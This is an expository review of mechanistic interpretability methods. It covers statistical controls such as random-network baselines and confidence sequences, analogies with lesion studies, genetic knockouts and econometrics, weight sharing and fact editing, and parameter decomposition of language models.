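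The salmon in that paper's title comes from a 2009 neuroscience experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found regions of its brain that seemed to respond. The analysis had tested many regions without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by chance.

The paper collects similar cases from interpretability, in which methods gave plausible results on networks with random weights. These methods include saliency maps (pictures of which parts of an input matter), probes, sparse autoencoders, methods that search for circuits and methods that match networks to algorithms.

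The evidence about circuits needs a caveat. The untrained networks in which Méloux and colleagues found several explanations happened to compute a logic gate, so they did contain a mechanism. Finding several explanations in them is therefore further evidence that explanations aren't unique, rather than a false positive like finding emotions in a dead salmon.

The paper's own experiments cover correlations and probes. To test a probe, the researchers train it on the real network, train new probes on B randomised copies of the network, and calculate

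p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

With 20 copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. The researchers used 100 copies in each of three experiments.

One probe predicted whether film reviews were positive from the activations of BERT, an older language model. It did much better than guessing on every layer, but on no layer did it do significantly better than on copies of BERT with random weights. A random network still gives different words different vectors, so a probe can learn which vectors tend to go with praise. A second probe predicted parts of speech, and it did better on BERT than on the random copies only in the middle layers.

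The third experiment used Pythia-160M, a small language model, to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The random copies kept the trained word vectors and randomised only the layers above them. The word vectors alone explained about 45% of the variation in location. Passing them through random layers reduced this to about 38%, while the trained layers raised it slightly. By the final layers, the trained network clearly outperformed the random copies. Comparing it only with guessing would have made its layers appear to add information about location that was mostly in the word vectors already.

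A control like this is therefore most useful for separating what a network learned from what its inputs and architecture provide anyway. A fully random network is often a poor comparison for patching. A copy of GPT-2 small with random weights has no preference for "Mary" over "John", so there is no behaviour for a circuit to explain. The paper suggests other controls that preserve more of the model, such as randomising one block of layers or using a partly trained version. Each rules out a different alternative explanation. None of them would show which of the 85 XOR circuits is right, because a circuit can easily score better than a random network and still score the same as the other 84.

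### Error bars on intervention scores

When two methods get similar scores on a benchmark, the difference may be due to chance. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, treats an interventional score as an average over a stated set of inputs and a stated set of interventions, then calculates how far the measured score might be from the true average. If every individual score lies between 0 and 1, and the researcher fixes the number of tests n in advance, the margin of error with 95% confidence is at most

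√(ln 40 / 2n)

For a margin of 0.05, this requires 738 tests. For 0.01, it requires about 18,400.

Fixing n in advance matters because researchers often watch data come in and stop when the results look good. The more often they check, the more likely they are to stop on a lucky streak. Asiaee uses *confidence sequences*, whose guarantee holds no matter when researchers stop. The simplest version has a margin of about 0.11 after 738 tests, roughly twice the margin with n fixed in advance. A more complicated version that takes advantage of low variation in the scores needed 10 to 30 times fewer tests in the paper's experiments.

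Researchers can also sample more often the interventions that seem likely to expose a failure. A plain average would then make the explanation look worse than it is, so they give less weight to the interventions they sampled more often. In tests on handwritten digits and on name circuits in GPT-2 small, this approach confirmed some high scores, but some apparent differences between methods had no statistical support.

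The guarantee applies only to the score the researcher chose. For patching, the paper uses the share of the clean behaviour that denoising restores, with negative values set to 0. Head 10.7, a negative name mover, would therefore mostly score 0, much like a head that does nothing. More data would make the score more precise but would not correct this problem. The choice of interventions also matters, because swapping each variable with a probability of 10% is a much gentler test than swapping it with a probability of 50%. The same explanation can pass the first test and fail the second.

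I would therefore expect these guarantees to be most useful for deciding between methods that measure the same thing.

 

### From a small model to a large one

Exhaustive searches are possible only in small networks, so it would help to know when a small network works the same way as a large one. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) propose a way to test whether two models use the same algorithm without first identifying the algorithm.

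One test of whether two models use the same algorithm is to make variants of each model that should keep its algorithm, then compare the models' internal activations. If the two models use different algorithms, a variant of the first should resemble the first more than the second. If they use the same algorithm, the variant should be equally likely to resemble either. The score runs from 0 (different algorithms) to 1 (the same algorithm).

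To check the score against known answers, they wrote six programs that test whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the programs sort the list and two count. They used Gupta and colleagues' technique to train 100 variants of each program. Variants of the same program scored high with one another. Different sorting programs averaged 0.43 with one another, and sorting programs averaged 0.01 with counting programs, so the score reflected differences among the sorting programs as well as the larger difference between sorting and counting.

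They then applied it to the name task in two families of language models, GPT-2 and Pythia. Average scores were 0.73 and 0.92 within the families and 0.13 between them. This agrees with earlier studies, which found one circuit in the GPT-2 models and a different one in Pythia models of all sizes. A researcher might therefore study the name task in Pythia-160M and apply the explanation to Pythia-2.8B.

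The language-model test is less independent than the test on the six programs because it relies on the circuits found in earlier studies. Sun and Toneva made variants of GPT-2 and Pythia by changing components that those studies had placed outside the circuit. If the studies missed a backup head, some of the variants may not have kept the original algorithm. Anyone who uses this method on a new task therefore needs a reasonably complete circuit first.

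## Perturbation studies in other sciences

Interpretability researchers took much of their vocabulary from older fields. "Ablation" comes from neuroscience, "knockout" from genetics, and "estimand" and "identification" from statistics and econometrics. Scientists designed the methods behind these words for brains, cells and economies, and each method assumes something about the structure of those systems. A borrowed method can fail on a neural network because its assumption is false there, or be unnecessary because the network doesn't have the problem the method was meant to solve.

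### Damaged brains and damaged computers

*Lesion inference* is one of the oldest ways to work out what a part of the brain does. Researchers find people who have lost an ability, look for a damaged region they share, and conclude that the ability requires that region. Brown (2014), in *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, imagines a neuropsychologist who does this with a hundred computers that have been hit with hammers. She picks out the few whose only problem is video output and finds that their damage overlaps on the video card. She correctly concludes that the display needs the video card, but she still doesn't know how a computer produces a picture.

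If damage to brain region A impairs one task but not another, the impaired task may be harder, so that damage anywhere would affect it first. Neuropsychologists therefore look for a *double dissociation*, in which damage to A impairs only task 1 and damage to B impairs only task 2. Difficulty alone can't explain both results, so neuropsychologists usually conclude that the two tasks depend on separate mechanisms. This conclusion assumes that the system has separable parts and that the undamaged parts keep working as before.

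Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried lesion inference on a machine that engineers understand completely. They simulated all 3,510 transistors of the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I, then damaged them one at a time and checked whether the chip could still start Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

| Games that failed to start | Number of transistors |
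|---|---|
| None | 1,565 |
| One | 186 |
| Two | 200 |
| All three | 1,560 |

(These counts add up to 3,511, one more than the chip has.)

Each transistor helps carry out a simple operation, such as adding two bits, that any program can use, so none is dedicated to a particular game. Which games fail without a given transistor depends on the operations they use, and Jonas and Kording therefore doubt that the pattern of failures would hold for other games. By the logic of lesion inference, however, the 186 transistors in the second row would count as specific to one game. There would even be a double dissociation if only Donkey Kong needed one transistor and only Space Invaders needed another.

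Brown's neuropsychologist reached a true conclusion by the same reasoning because she was looking at whole cards, each with its own job. Lesion inference therefore depends on choosing a unit that matches how the machine divides its work. Jonas and Kording accept that removing the entire graphics chip might roughly separate functions, but they wouldn't call the result understanding.

The researchers "removed" each transistor by forcing it permanently on. Forcing it off might have given different counts, just as zero ablation and mean ablation give different results in a transformer. Their simulator was too slow to play the games, so they counted a game as working if the chip drew its first frame. They suggest that lesions would be more informative if researchers could control exactly which code the chip was running. Interpretability researchers get some of this control by using a pair of prompts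 that differ in one respect, although the network still runs all its other operations on both prompts.

Recurrence and recovery make brain lesions even harder to interpret. Many brain regions send signals back to the regions that feed them. If A and B excite each other, damage to A also weakens B, so a patient may lose an ability that depends directly on B but not on A. During recovery, as Jonas and Kording point out, other regions can take over from damaged ones. If a patient still has an ability months after an injury, the damaged region may never have contributed to it, or another region may have taken over.

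An ablated network doesn't recover as an injured brain can, because its weights stay fixed during the experiment. Backup heads respond within the same forward pass, but a researcher can prevent this by holding them at their original values, whereas a neurologist can't hold the rest of a brain in its pre-injury state. Retraining a network after deleting part of it is much closer to a brain's recovery.

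### Knockouts in pairs

Geneticists deal with backup more systematically. They delete or disable a gene, which is called a *knockout*, and compare the mutant with the unaltered *wild type*. *The Genetic Landscape of a Cell* (Costanzo, Baryshnikova and colleagues, 2010) reports that only about 20% of yeast's roughly 6,000 genes are essential, meaning that the cell dies if that gene alone is deleted. When a deletion seems harmless, the gene may do very little, or another gene may cover for it. Knocking out both genes can reveal this backup. If the cell survives either deletion alone but dies from both together, the pair acts as an OR gate, and geneticists call it *synthetic lethal*.

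Measuring an interaction takes four strains, as Taylor, Siegel and Galitski (2007) explain in *Network motif analysis of a multi-mode genetic-interaction network*: the wild type, mutant A, mutant B and the double mutant. A common measure of a mutant's fitness, W, is its growth rate divided by the wild type's. The interaction is

ε = W(AB) − E(AB)

where E(AB) is the fitness to expect if the two mutations act independently. A negative ε means that the double mutant is worse off than expected. A positive one often means that both genes belong to the same pathway, since the second deletion does little harm if the first has already disabled it.

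The result depends on how researchers calculate the expected fitness. Mani, St.Onge and colleagues (2008), in *Defining genetic interaction*, compared four rules that geneticists had used. Suppose the single mutants have fitnesses of 0.8 and 0.7, and the double mutant has a fitness of 0.6:

| Rule for the expected fitness | Expected | Interaction |
|---|---|---|
| Product: multiply the two fitnesses | 0.56 | +0.04 |
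| Additive: add the two losses | 0.50 | +0.10 |
| Minimum: take the less fit mutant | 0.70 | −0.10 |

The fourth rule, Log, gives almost the same answer as the product. The same measurements show a positive interaction between the genes under two of the rules in the table and a negative one under the other. The choice of rule mattered in practice because studies using the minimum rule were the only support for 52% of the 13,901 synthetic interactions in a major yeast database. Mani and colleagues found that the product rule was better at identifying genes with related functions. They reasoned that few pairs of genes share any specific function, so under a good rule most interactions should be close to zero.

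Fuentes Valenzuela, Francois and Skotheim, in *The Product neutrality function defining genetic interactions emerges from mechanistic models*, give the product rule a theoretical basis in models of cell growth. But the rule may not suit other measurements. *Condition-specific genetic interaction maps reveal crosstalk* measured the level of a stress protein instead of growth. Deleting one gene added a roughly constant amount of the protein in most double mutants, while deleting another multiplied the level by about 1.5, so no single rule fit both genes.

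### The same arithmetic for heads

With the additive rule, the calculation is the same as for two patched heads. Let W be the logit difference instead of fitness, and let W(0) be its value in the unaltered network. Then

ε = W(AB) − W(A) − W(B) + W(0)

The cross-interaction between two components is the geneticist's interaction score with the sign reversed, because it compares how much is lost rather than how much remains. In the Greater-Than task, ablating both MLP layers together causes an extra loss of 0.216, which a geneticist would write as −0.216 and call a negative interaction.

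INT, the gap between noising and denoising, is also a genetic interaction if we treat a head and its bypass as two genes. The clean run is the wild type. Noising breaks only the head, denoising breaks only the bypass, and the corrupted run breaks both. Applying the genetic interaction formula to these four outputs gives exactly INT, including its sign.

As in genetics, whether two interventions interact can depend on the scale used to measure their effects. *Resolving discrepancies between chimeric and multiplicative measures of higher-order epistasis* (2025) notes that mutations whose effects on fitness multiply have additive effects on log-fitness. The logit difference between two tokens is already on a log scale, since it equals the log of the ratio of their probabilities. Suppose the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" is 3 in the intact network, 2 after patching either of two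 heads and 1 after patching both. The effects add up, so the heads don't interact on this scale. If the researcher instead reports the probability of "Mary" out of the two names, the values are 0.95, 0.88 and 0.73. Adding the losses from the single patches predicts 0.81 for the double patch, so the same heads now show an interaction of −0.08. Anyone who reports an interaction should therefore say which scale they used and why independent effects should add on it.

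### What the yeast screens found

The 2010 study tested 5.4 million pairs of genes and found about 170,000 interactions. Costanzo, VanderSluis and colleagues (2016), in *A global genetic interaction network maps a wiring diagram of cellular function*, expanded this to more than 23 million double mutants covering 5,416 genes. They found about 550,000 negative and 350,000 positive interactions, or roughly one for every 25 double mutants. Essential genes had five times as many interactions as the others. Deleting an essential gene kills the cell, so the researchers used temperature-sensitive versions and grew the cells at a temperature where the gene worked poorly but the cells survived.

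A gene's whole pattern of interactions often gave clues to its function, because genes with related functions tend to interact with the same partners. In the 2010 screen, three genes had patterns like those of a group that helps sort the protein Gap1, which suggested that they were involved in the same process. The researchers tested this prediction in a separate experiment by deleting each of the three genes, and each deletion disrupted the sorting and transport of Gap1.

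GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads, about one five-hundredth of the number of gene pairs in the 2010 screen, so a similar map of its heads is quite feasible. Heads with similar interaction patterns might work together even if none has much effect alone. The method for essential genes is also worth copying. If removing an early layer ruins every task, a researcher can instead scale its output down to 70% and look for interactions with other components.

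A map of pairwise interactions would still miss heads that take over only after a whole group is removed. Interactions may also be much more common in a transformer than in yeast, because every head adds to the same residual stream. If so, researchers couldn't choose a rule by assuming that most interactions are near zero.

### No interference

Econometricians often can't run experiments on the people and economies they study, so they pay close attention to the assumptions behind a causal claim. *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (Lin and Liu, 2026) describes standard assumptions, including *no interference*, which means that one unit's treatment doesn't affect another unit's outcome. No interference is part of the "stable unit treatment value assumption" (SUTVA).

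Suppose 200 people compete for 100 jobs, and half of them receive coaching. The coached group gets 60 of the jobs and the other group gets 40. Coaching everyone would create no jobs, so the difference of 20 percentage points in employment doesn't measure the effect of offering coaching to all. The coached people did better partly at the expense of the others.

Some causal methods assume that intervening on one unit doesn't affect the others. Whether a network meets this assumption depends on what the units are. Separate prompts meet it, because each run starts with the same weights and nothing carries over from the last. The tokens of one generated text don't, since each token influences the later ones. Attention heads don't either, because ablating a name mover head changes a backup head's output. Adding up the heads' separate effects, as if they were independent people in a trial, would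 ignore these interactions.

*Unconfoundedness* means that, among people with the same recorded characteristics, who gets the treatment is unrelated to how well they would have done with or without it. If motivated people are more likely to sign up for coaching and nobody has measured motivation, the estimated effect of coaching will include some of the effect of motivation.

### An audit of interpretability papers

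Economists who claim a causal effect normally explain early in the paper why their data and assumptions identify it. Lin and Liu want interpretability researchers to adopt this norm, without necessarily adopting any econometric method. They ask authors to:

- say in the abstract whether the claim is causal;
- name the strategy that identifies it;
- list the assumptions in a numbered section, with reasons to believe them;
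- test each core assumption, analyse what happens if it fails, or say what evidence would count against it;
- discuss how the conclusions would change if key assumptions failed.

They audited two sets of papers to find out how far current practice is from this. They checked each paper for a dedicated section on identification assumptions and for what they call validation-metric substitution, which means supporting a causal claim with a good score, such as a circuit's faithfulness, without stating what else the claim assumes.

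| | First audit | Second audit |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 10, which they chose deliberately | 30 |
| Coders | one | two |
| Material | includes searches of the main text | title, abstract and metadata only |
| Papers with a dedicated section | 0 | 0 |
| Papers that substitute a metric | 5, and 3 more in part | 19 or 26, depending on how they settle disagreements |

The second zero is very weak evidence because the coders read only abstracts, which don't contain numbered sections. The zero in the first audit is stronger evidence, but Lin and Liu acknowledge that a small, deliberately chosen sample can't establish how common the problem is.

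The two coders also agreed only modestly. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.43 for metric substitution and 0.26 for whether a paper disclosed its assumptions. Lin and Liu argue that the low agreement supports their case, because clear statements would be easy to code. It could equally mean that the coding rules were vague or that the abstracts left out the relevant information.

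Lin and Liu's coding of the name-circuit paper seems too harsh. They record it as having no sensitivity analysis and no test that could have falsified its assumptions. But Wang and colleagues tested whether their circuit was complete and reported that it wasn't. Completeness is one of the assumptions that Lin and Liu say the paper should have stated, though Wang and colleagues didn't put their test under the heading of identification.

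The case for the norm doesn't depend on the audit. A researcher who claims that a patched component is *the* mechanism must assume that the patch didn't activate some other pathway and that the score captures the behaviour. Readers can test such assumptions sooner if authors state them. Lin and Liu cite as an example a 2025 study by Leask and colleagues, which found that about a third of the features in a larger sparse autoencoder were absent from a smaller one. This was a problem for earlier work that had treated such features as a model's basic units without stating this assumption.

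Some researchers may object that interpretability is engineering and doesn't need the tools of causal science. Lin and Liu reply that the norm applies only to papers that use causal language. This limit could encourage authors to reword their claims instead of supporting them. Lin and Liu also respond to the objection that formal assumptions are premature, arguing that existing experiments already rely on them.

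A more serious risk is that authors might paste the same list into every paper, especially since Lin and Liu supply templates to copy. Lin and Liu want reviewers to distinguish real statements from perfunctory ones, but this is hard to enforce. A few sentences specific to the experiment would probably be more useful than a standard section. They could state what replaced the component's value, whether later components could respond, and what result would have counted against the explanation.

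### Five points of comparison

| | Brains | Yeast cells | Economies | Trained networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of intervening | high, and often limited to existing injuries | low per strain, high for a full screen | high, and sometimes prohibitive | low, usually one forward pass |
| Known wiring | complete only for very small nervous systems | partial | partial at best | complete |
| Exact repeatability | no | no, but many near-identical cells are available | no | yes, with the random draws fixed and apart from rounding on some hardware |
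| Feedback | throughout | throughout | throughout | none within an ordinary pass, some when output returns as input |
| Separability of parts | rough | clean deletions, but some genes have many roles | poor, because people and markets affect one another | clean interventions, but one part may serve many functions |

Networks have a clear advantage on the first three points. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe observations of a network as exact and experiments on it as perfectly reproducible, yet they still consider it poorly understood. Similarly, in biology, the full wiring diagram of the worm *C. elegans* did not by itself explain the worm's behaviour, as He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) note in *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks*, which favours borrowing more from neuroscience.

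The simulated microprocessor resembles a network more closely than any of the three natural systems do in the effort experiments take, wiring and repeatability. It was also easier in principle to separate into parts, because engineers had designed it in modules. Lesions still gave misleading results because the transistors served many programs. Trained networks are similarly hard to separate, because weights are reused and concepts are spread over many units.

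### Tools for problems that networks don't have

Many econometric methods deal with unmeasured confounding. One of them uses an *instrumental variable*, which changes who gets a treatment but affects the outcome in no other way, such as a lottery for places on a coaching course. Researchers use an instrument because they can't assign the treatment themselves. An interpretability researcher can set an activation directly, which removes every other influence on it, measured or not. The researcher can therefore measure the effect with one more run instead of estimating it indirectly with an instrument.

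Neuroscientists use *Granger causality* to guess at influence between brain regions by checking whether the past of one signal improves predictions of another. When Jonas and Kording applied it to a microprocessor, it correctly indicated that the registers influence the accumulator, but it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers when the chip was running Pitfall. Researchers who can intervene on a network's activations have no reason to rely on prediction instead.

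Statistical reforms from the human sciences transfer better. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes how groups of neuroscientists reached different results from the same data and question. It adds that psychologists responded to false positives in their own field with *pre-registration*, committing to an analysis before seeing the results. False positives are a worse problem when interventions are quick to run, because a researcher can try hundreds of prompts, replacement values and metrics in an afternoon and report the combination that worked.

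Confounding is also a problem when researchers can't set the variable they care about. Someone who can only send prompts to a commercial model has no access to its activations. Testing how a kind of training data affected a model would require retraining it, which may be too expensive. Even with full access, setting an activation may not isolate the concept a researcher wants to study. If a patch meant to change "harmful" also changes "rude", and the model then refuses more often, either change could be the cause, even if the intervention on the activation was perfectly controlled.

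## Experiments on shared parameters

Patching an activation doesn't change any of the network's weights, so later components respond to the new value using the same equations as before. Causal theorists call this property *independent mechanisms*, meaning that changing one equation of a causal model leaves the others unchanged. The backup heads in GPT-2 small are consistent with this property. Removing the name movers changes the backup heads' outputs, but not the function that computes those outputs from their inputs.

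Changing one weight usually changes many equations at once. A transformer applies the same matrices at every token position, so on a 15-token sentence it uses each weight of an attention head 15 times. A model writing text uses the weight again for every new token, and a looped transformer uses it again on every pass through the loop. A model may also use the same weight for many different tasks.

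### One weight, two uses

A network with two equations is enough to show the problem:

h = w·x₁

y = w·(h + x₂)

With w = 2 and both inputs equal to 1, h is 2 and y is 2 × (2 + 1) = 6. Software can zero the weight in one equation and keep it in the other, which gives these results:

| Intervention | h | y | Change in y |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| Set h to 0 | 0 | 2 | −4 |
| Zero w in its first use | 0 | 2 | −4 |
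| Zero w in its second use | 2 | 0 | −6 |
| Zero w in both uses | 0 | 0 | −6 |

The separate effects of the two uses add up to −10, but zeroing both lowers y by only 6. The first use affects y only through the second, so once the second is zero, the first has nothing left to change. (A geneticist would score this as an interaction of +4, as for two genes in the same pathway.)

Setting h to 0 has the same effect as zeroing w in its first use. The activation patch correctly shows what h contributes. But a researcher who used the patch to predict y after deleting w from the network would expect 2, while the actual value would be 0.

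When a shared weight changes slightly, the effects through its separate uses approximately add up. For these inputs y = w² + w, so raising w from 2 to 2.01 raises y by about 0.05, of which 0.02 comes from the first use and 0.03 from the second. Training relies on this when it adds the gradients from all of a weight's uses. Extrapolating the same slope to w = 0 predicts a fall of 10, but the actual fall is 6, so gradients can be a poor estimate of the effect of removing a shared weight.

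### A copy for every use

One reply is that each use of the weight could have its own variable:

h = w₁·x₁

y = w₂·(h + x₂)

Changing w₁ now doesn't change the equation for y. This restores the ordinary causal model, much as unrolling does for a recurrent network. Every row of the table is an ordinary intervention on this model, including the last, which sets two variables at once. The reply is correct, so shared weights don't need a new causal theory.

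But a researcher still has to choose which intervention to make. An edited or retrained model normally has one value for each weight, so only interventions that change all the copies together show how such a model would behave. Adding up the effects of changing single copies won't give the effect of changing them all, as the example shows, and there are far too many combinations of copies to test.

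The copied graph also covers only one forward pass, while an edited weight stays edited for every later prompt. Unlike a patch, a lasting edit therefore violates the assumption of no interference between prompts.

Patching an activation shows which component carries the repeated name at a particular position in a particular sentence. To learn how the model will behave after someone deletes, edits or retrains part of it, the researcher has to change the weights everywhere they occur and test prompts unrelated to the edit. Zeroing a weight at a single position shows only what it contributes there.

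### Learning to add twice

A transformer shares weights between positions by design. In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) tested whether small networks also *learn* to share weights between tasks. They trained a network, froze its weights, and then trained a mask that either kept or removed each weight. The mask had to preserve performance on one chosen task while keeping as few weights as possible. They masked weights rather than neurons because two tasks can use the same neuron through different weights.

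In one experiment, the network had to compute a + b and c + d (both modulo 100), with separate inputs and outputs for the two sums. A programmer would write one addition routine and call it twice. The feedforward network did something else:

| Weights left in the network | Accuracy on a + b | Accuracy on c + d |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 100% |
| Those the mask kept for a + b | 100% | 1% |
| All except those | 20% | 94% |

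Guessing would score 1%. The separation was even clearer in a recurrent network, where the figures in the last row were 2% and 100%. These networks had learned addition twice, using mostly different weights each time.

When addition and multiplication used the same inputs and outputs, the network shared more weights in the first and last layers than in between. Csordás and colleagues conclude that sharing depends more on where data enters and leaves the network than on whether two tasks need the same operation. They suggest that reuse is hard to learn because the network would have to bring both pairs of numbers to the same place, in the same format, and then send the answers to different places. An ordinary layer has to do this routing with the same weights that transform the data.

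I wouldn't extend this result to language models. The networks had spare capacity, and in a series of image tasks from the same study, sharing increased only when free weights ran out. A language model has far more tasks to fit into its weights. It also applies the same weights at every position, so it could add two pairs of numbers at different positions without learning a second adder.

Newer evidence comes from transformers trained to have few non-zero weights. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) report that 12 to 31% of the individual weights have a single short description of what they are for. This is encouraging, but most weights still lack such a description, even though these networks have an unusually simple structure. Some of these weights may have several uses, and others may have one use that is hard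 to describe.

### The same heads in two tasks

Studies of circuits have found much more reuse. Merullo and colleagues (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, compared the name task in GPT-2 medium with a task about the colours of listed objects. The two circuits shared about 78% of their attention heads and worked in largely the same way.

This overlap doesn't contradict the mask results, because two tasks can share a head without sharing weights. A head in GPT-2 medium has about 260,000 weights, and each task could rely on a different combination of them. But deleting a shared head to switch off one task may damage the other, and an experiment that measures only the first task won't detect the damage.

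Reuse also varies from case to case. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) selected heads using symbolic prompts and found that they also had effects on ordinary-language prompts. Both kinds of prompt ended in a yes-or-no answer, so the shared heads might weigh evidence in both or might only help produce the answer. The paper also cites a 2024 study by Nainani and colleagues, in which the name circuit carried over to reworded prompts but gained extra connections. The 2026 paper advises against assuming either reuse or its absence in a new setting, which seems right.

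### Locating a fact and editing it

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether the place where patching suggests a model stores a fact is a good place to change that fact. They used 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter language model, completed correctly.

The researchers used *causal tracing*, a form of denoising, to locate a fact. Given the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of", the model assigned "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. Adding random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle" reduced this to 0.001. The researchers then restored clean activations in a few neighbouring layers at a time and measured how much of the lost probability returned.

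They edited facts mainly with ROME, which changes the weights of one MLP layer so that the model gives a chosen false answer, for example that a university in Madrid is in Sweden. They applied ROME at different layers and compared how well each edit worked with the tracing result for the same fact and layer.

Tracing results were almost unrelated to edit success. At layer 6, the usual place to edit, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%.

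The 94.7% needs careful interpretation. ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so much of the variation probably comes from that one layer, which left little for tracing to explain. Still, if an edit works at almost any layer, its success can't depend much on where the fact was. The researchers also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact, but tracing never explained more than an extra 3.2% of the variation.

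Hase and colleagues think tracing shows where information about the fact is during a forward pass, which is a separate question from which layer to edit. They don't conclude that tracing is wrong. An edit at another layer can override that information because each layer adds to the output of earlier layers. The study covered short English prompts and two models of up to 6 billion parameters, so it doesn't show that localisation never helps.

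More recent work has found some benefits. But in a controlled experiment on *unlearning* (making a model forget chosen information), *Storage Is Not Strategy* (2026) accurately identified a site that the experimenters had planted, and its location didn't predict which intervention worked better. The best weights to change depended on the training objective and the kind of information.

*Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) trained AI agents on corrections of their failures. One version trained only the layers that causal tests had picked out, and the other trained all of them. On a Qwen model, the local version adjusted 3.3 million parameters and the full version 15 million. The local version scored slightly worse on a measure the paper calls burden (0.225 against 0.205, where lower is better), but it did less damage to behaviour that was already good. Training an equal number of randomly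 chosen layers would help to show whether this benefit came from using causal tests to choose the layers.

The most favourable result comes from *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026), which located attention heads whose ablation removed a chosen capability. Ablating these heads should remove the capability because the test that finds them also measures the effect of switching them off, whereas writing a new fact into a model is a different operation from that test.

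### Splitting the weights into parts

The methods so far take their units from the architecture. *Parameter decomposition* looks for units in the weights themselves, even if they cut across neurons, heads and layers. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, treat all the weights of a network as one long vector and write it as a sum of other vectors of the same length, called parameter components. The components should:

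- add up to the original weights;
- be few in number on any one input, with the rest removable;
- each be as simple as possible.

Their method, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), used gradients to estimate which components mattered on each input. It took a lot of compute because every component was as large as the whole network. Researchers also had to guess in advance how many components an input would use. Gradients can also give a poor estimate of the effect of removal, as in the example with w.

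Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, addressed these problems. They write each weight matrix as a sum of simpler matrices:

W ≈ U₁V₁ᵀ + U₂V₂ᵀ + …

Each term reads from one direction in activation space (V) and writes to another (U). A second network predicts a number g between 0 and 1 for each term, which says how important the term is on the current input. Training then multiplies the term by

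m = g + (1 − g)r

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. If g is 1, the term stays at full strength. If g is 0, it can end up at any strength from 0 to 1, and the output should stay the same. The objective penalises changes in the output, differences between the sum and the original weights, and high values of g. The last penalty stops the method from calling everything important.

The researchers tested the method on toy models whose mechanisms they believed they knew. One compresses five numbers into two and expands them back into five, using the same matrix W for both steps, so W is a shared parameter like w. The method recovered the five columns of W almost exactly. Another model computes 100 functions with only 50 neurons, and the method found one part of the input matrix for each function. It also worked on models that spread these computations over two or three layers.

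The output matrix of the 100-function model shows a weakness of these tests. APD had split it into about 100 parts, while the newer method found a single mechanism. The newer method's developers now think APD was wrong, but they admit they were originally unsure of the right answer, so the toy model wasn't really a test against a known mechanism for that matrix.

### Decomposing a language model

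*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) applied the stochastic method to small transformers. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) then decomposed the 24 weight matrices between the input and output embeddings of a complete four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They found about 10,000 active parts, of which the model used an average of 205 at each token position.

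Their method, VPD, adds an adversary that searches for the most damaging way to weaken the supposedly unimportant parts. If two of these parts push the output in opposite directions and cancel out, a test that removes all the unimportant parts together could miss them. The adversary would find that removing only one of them changes the output. The researchers use the same argument against subnetworks found with learned masks, which they think are unlikely to survive partial removal of the weights outside the mask.

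VPD doesn't fully pass its own test. After 20 steps of adversarial search, the output's KL divergence from the original was 0.83, where 0 means identical predictions. After 320 steps, it was 40. The researchers think some fragility is acceptable, since an adversary can exploit noise in parts that hardly matter, but they don't know how much fragility to accept. Accuracy is also limited, since with only the important parts switched on, the model predicted text about as well as the original had after 12% of its training.

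VPD assigns importance separately at each position, so it can switch a part off for one token and leave it on for the next. In effect, it treats each use of a weight as a separate copy. But when the researchers edited the model by hand to change its emoticon predictions, they changed the weights for every position and every prompt.

Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, reduce the computation needed by decomposing only what a model uses on chosen inputs. They studied how models complete two common lines of Python code, "import numpy as" with "np" and "import pandas as" with "pd". In the four-layer model, 69 of the 77 parts they found using both prompts together also appeared when they used each prompt separately. Of these, 18 matched only the numpy prompt, 19 only the pandas prompt, and 32 both, so the model uses many of the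 same parts for the two memorised phrases.

In a 12-layer model with 85 million non-embedding parameters, they erased either completion, "np" for numpy or "pd" for pandas, by removing the parts specific to it, with almost no effect on other text. When they swapped the output directions of two pairs of parts, the model completed numpy with "pd" and pandas with "np". This is strong evidence that they had located these associations in the weights, because the training objective did not require the parts to be swappable.

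The edits affected little else because the decomposition also used ordinary text. When the researchers used only the two prompts, the parts reproduced the right completions, but removing any of them damaged the model's behaviour elsewhere. They had the same problem after isolating 1,638 parts that process CSS, a language for styling web pages. Those parts could handle CSS without the rest of the model, but many also processed other text, so deleting them all wasn't a sensible way to remove the model's ability to handle CSS.

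### Larger models and redundant weights

In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) decomposed only one weight matrix of Qwen-3-8B. Their largest model-wide decomposition covers all 72 matrices in the layers of GPT-2 small. Their method ties each part to a feature of the activations and checks that part at the output of its own matrix, rather than at the end of the network. In the name task, removing two parts of head 8.6, an S-inhibition head, largely suppressed its attention to the repeated name.

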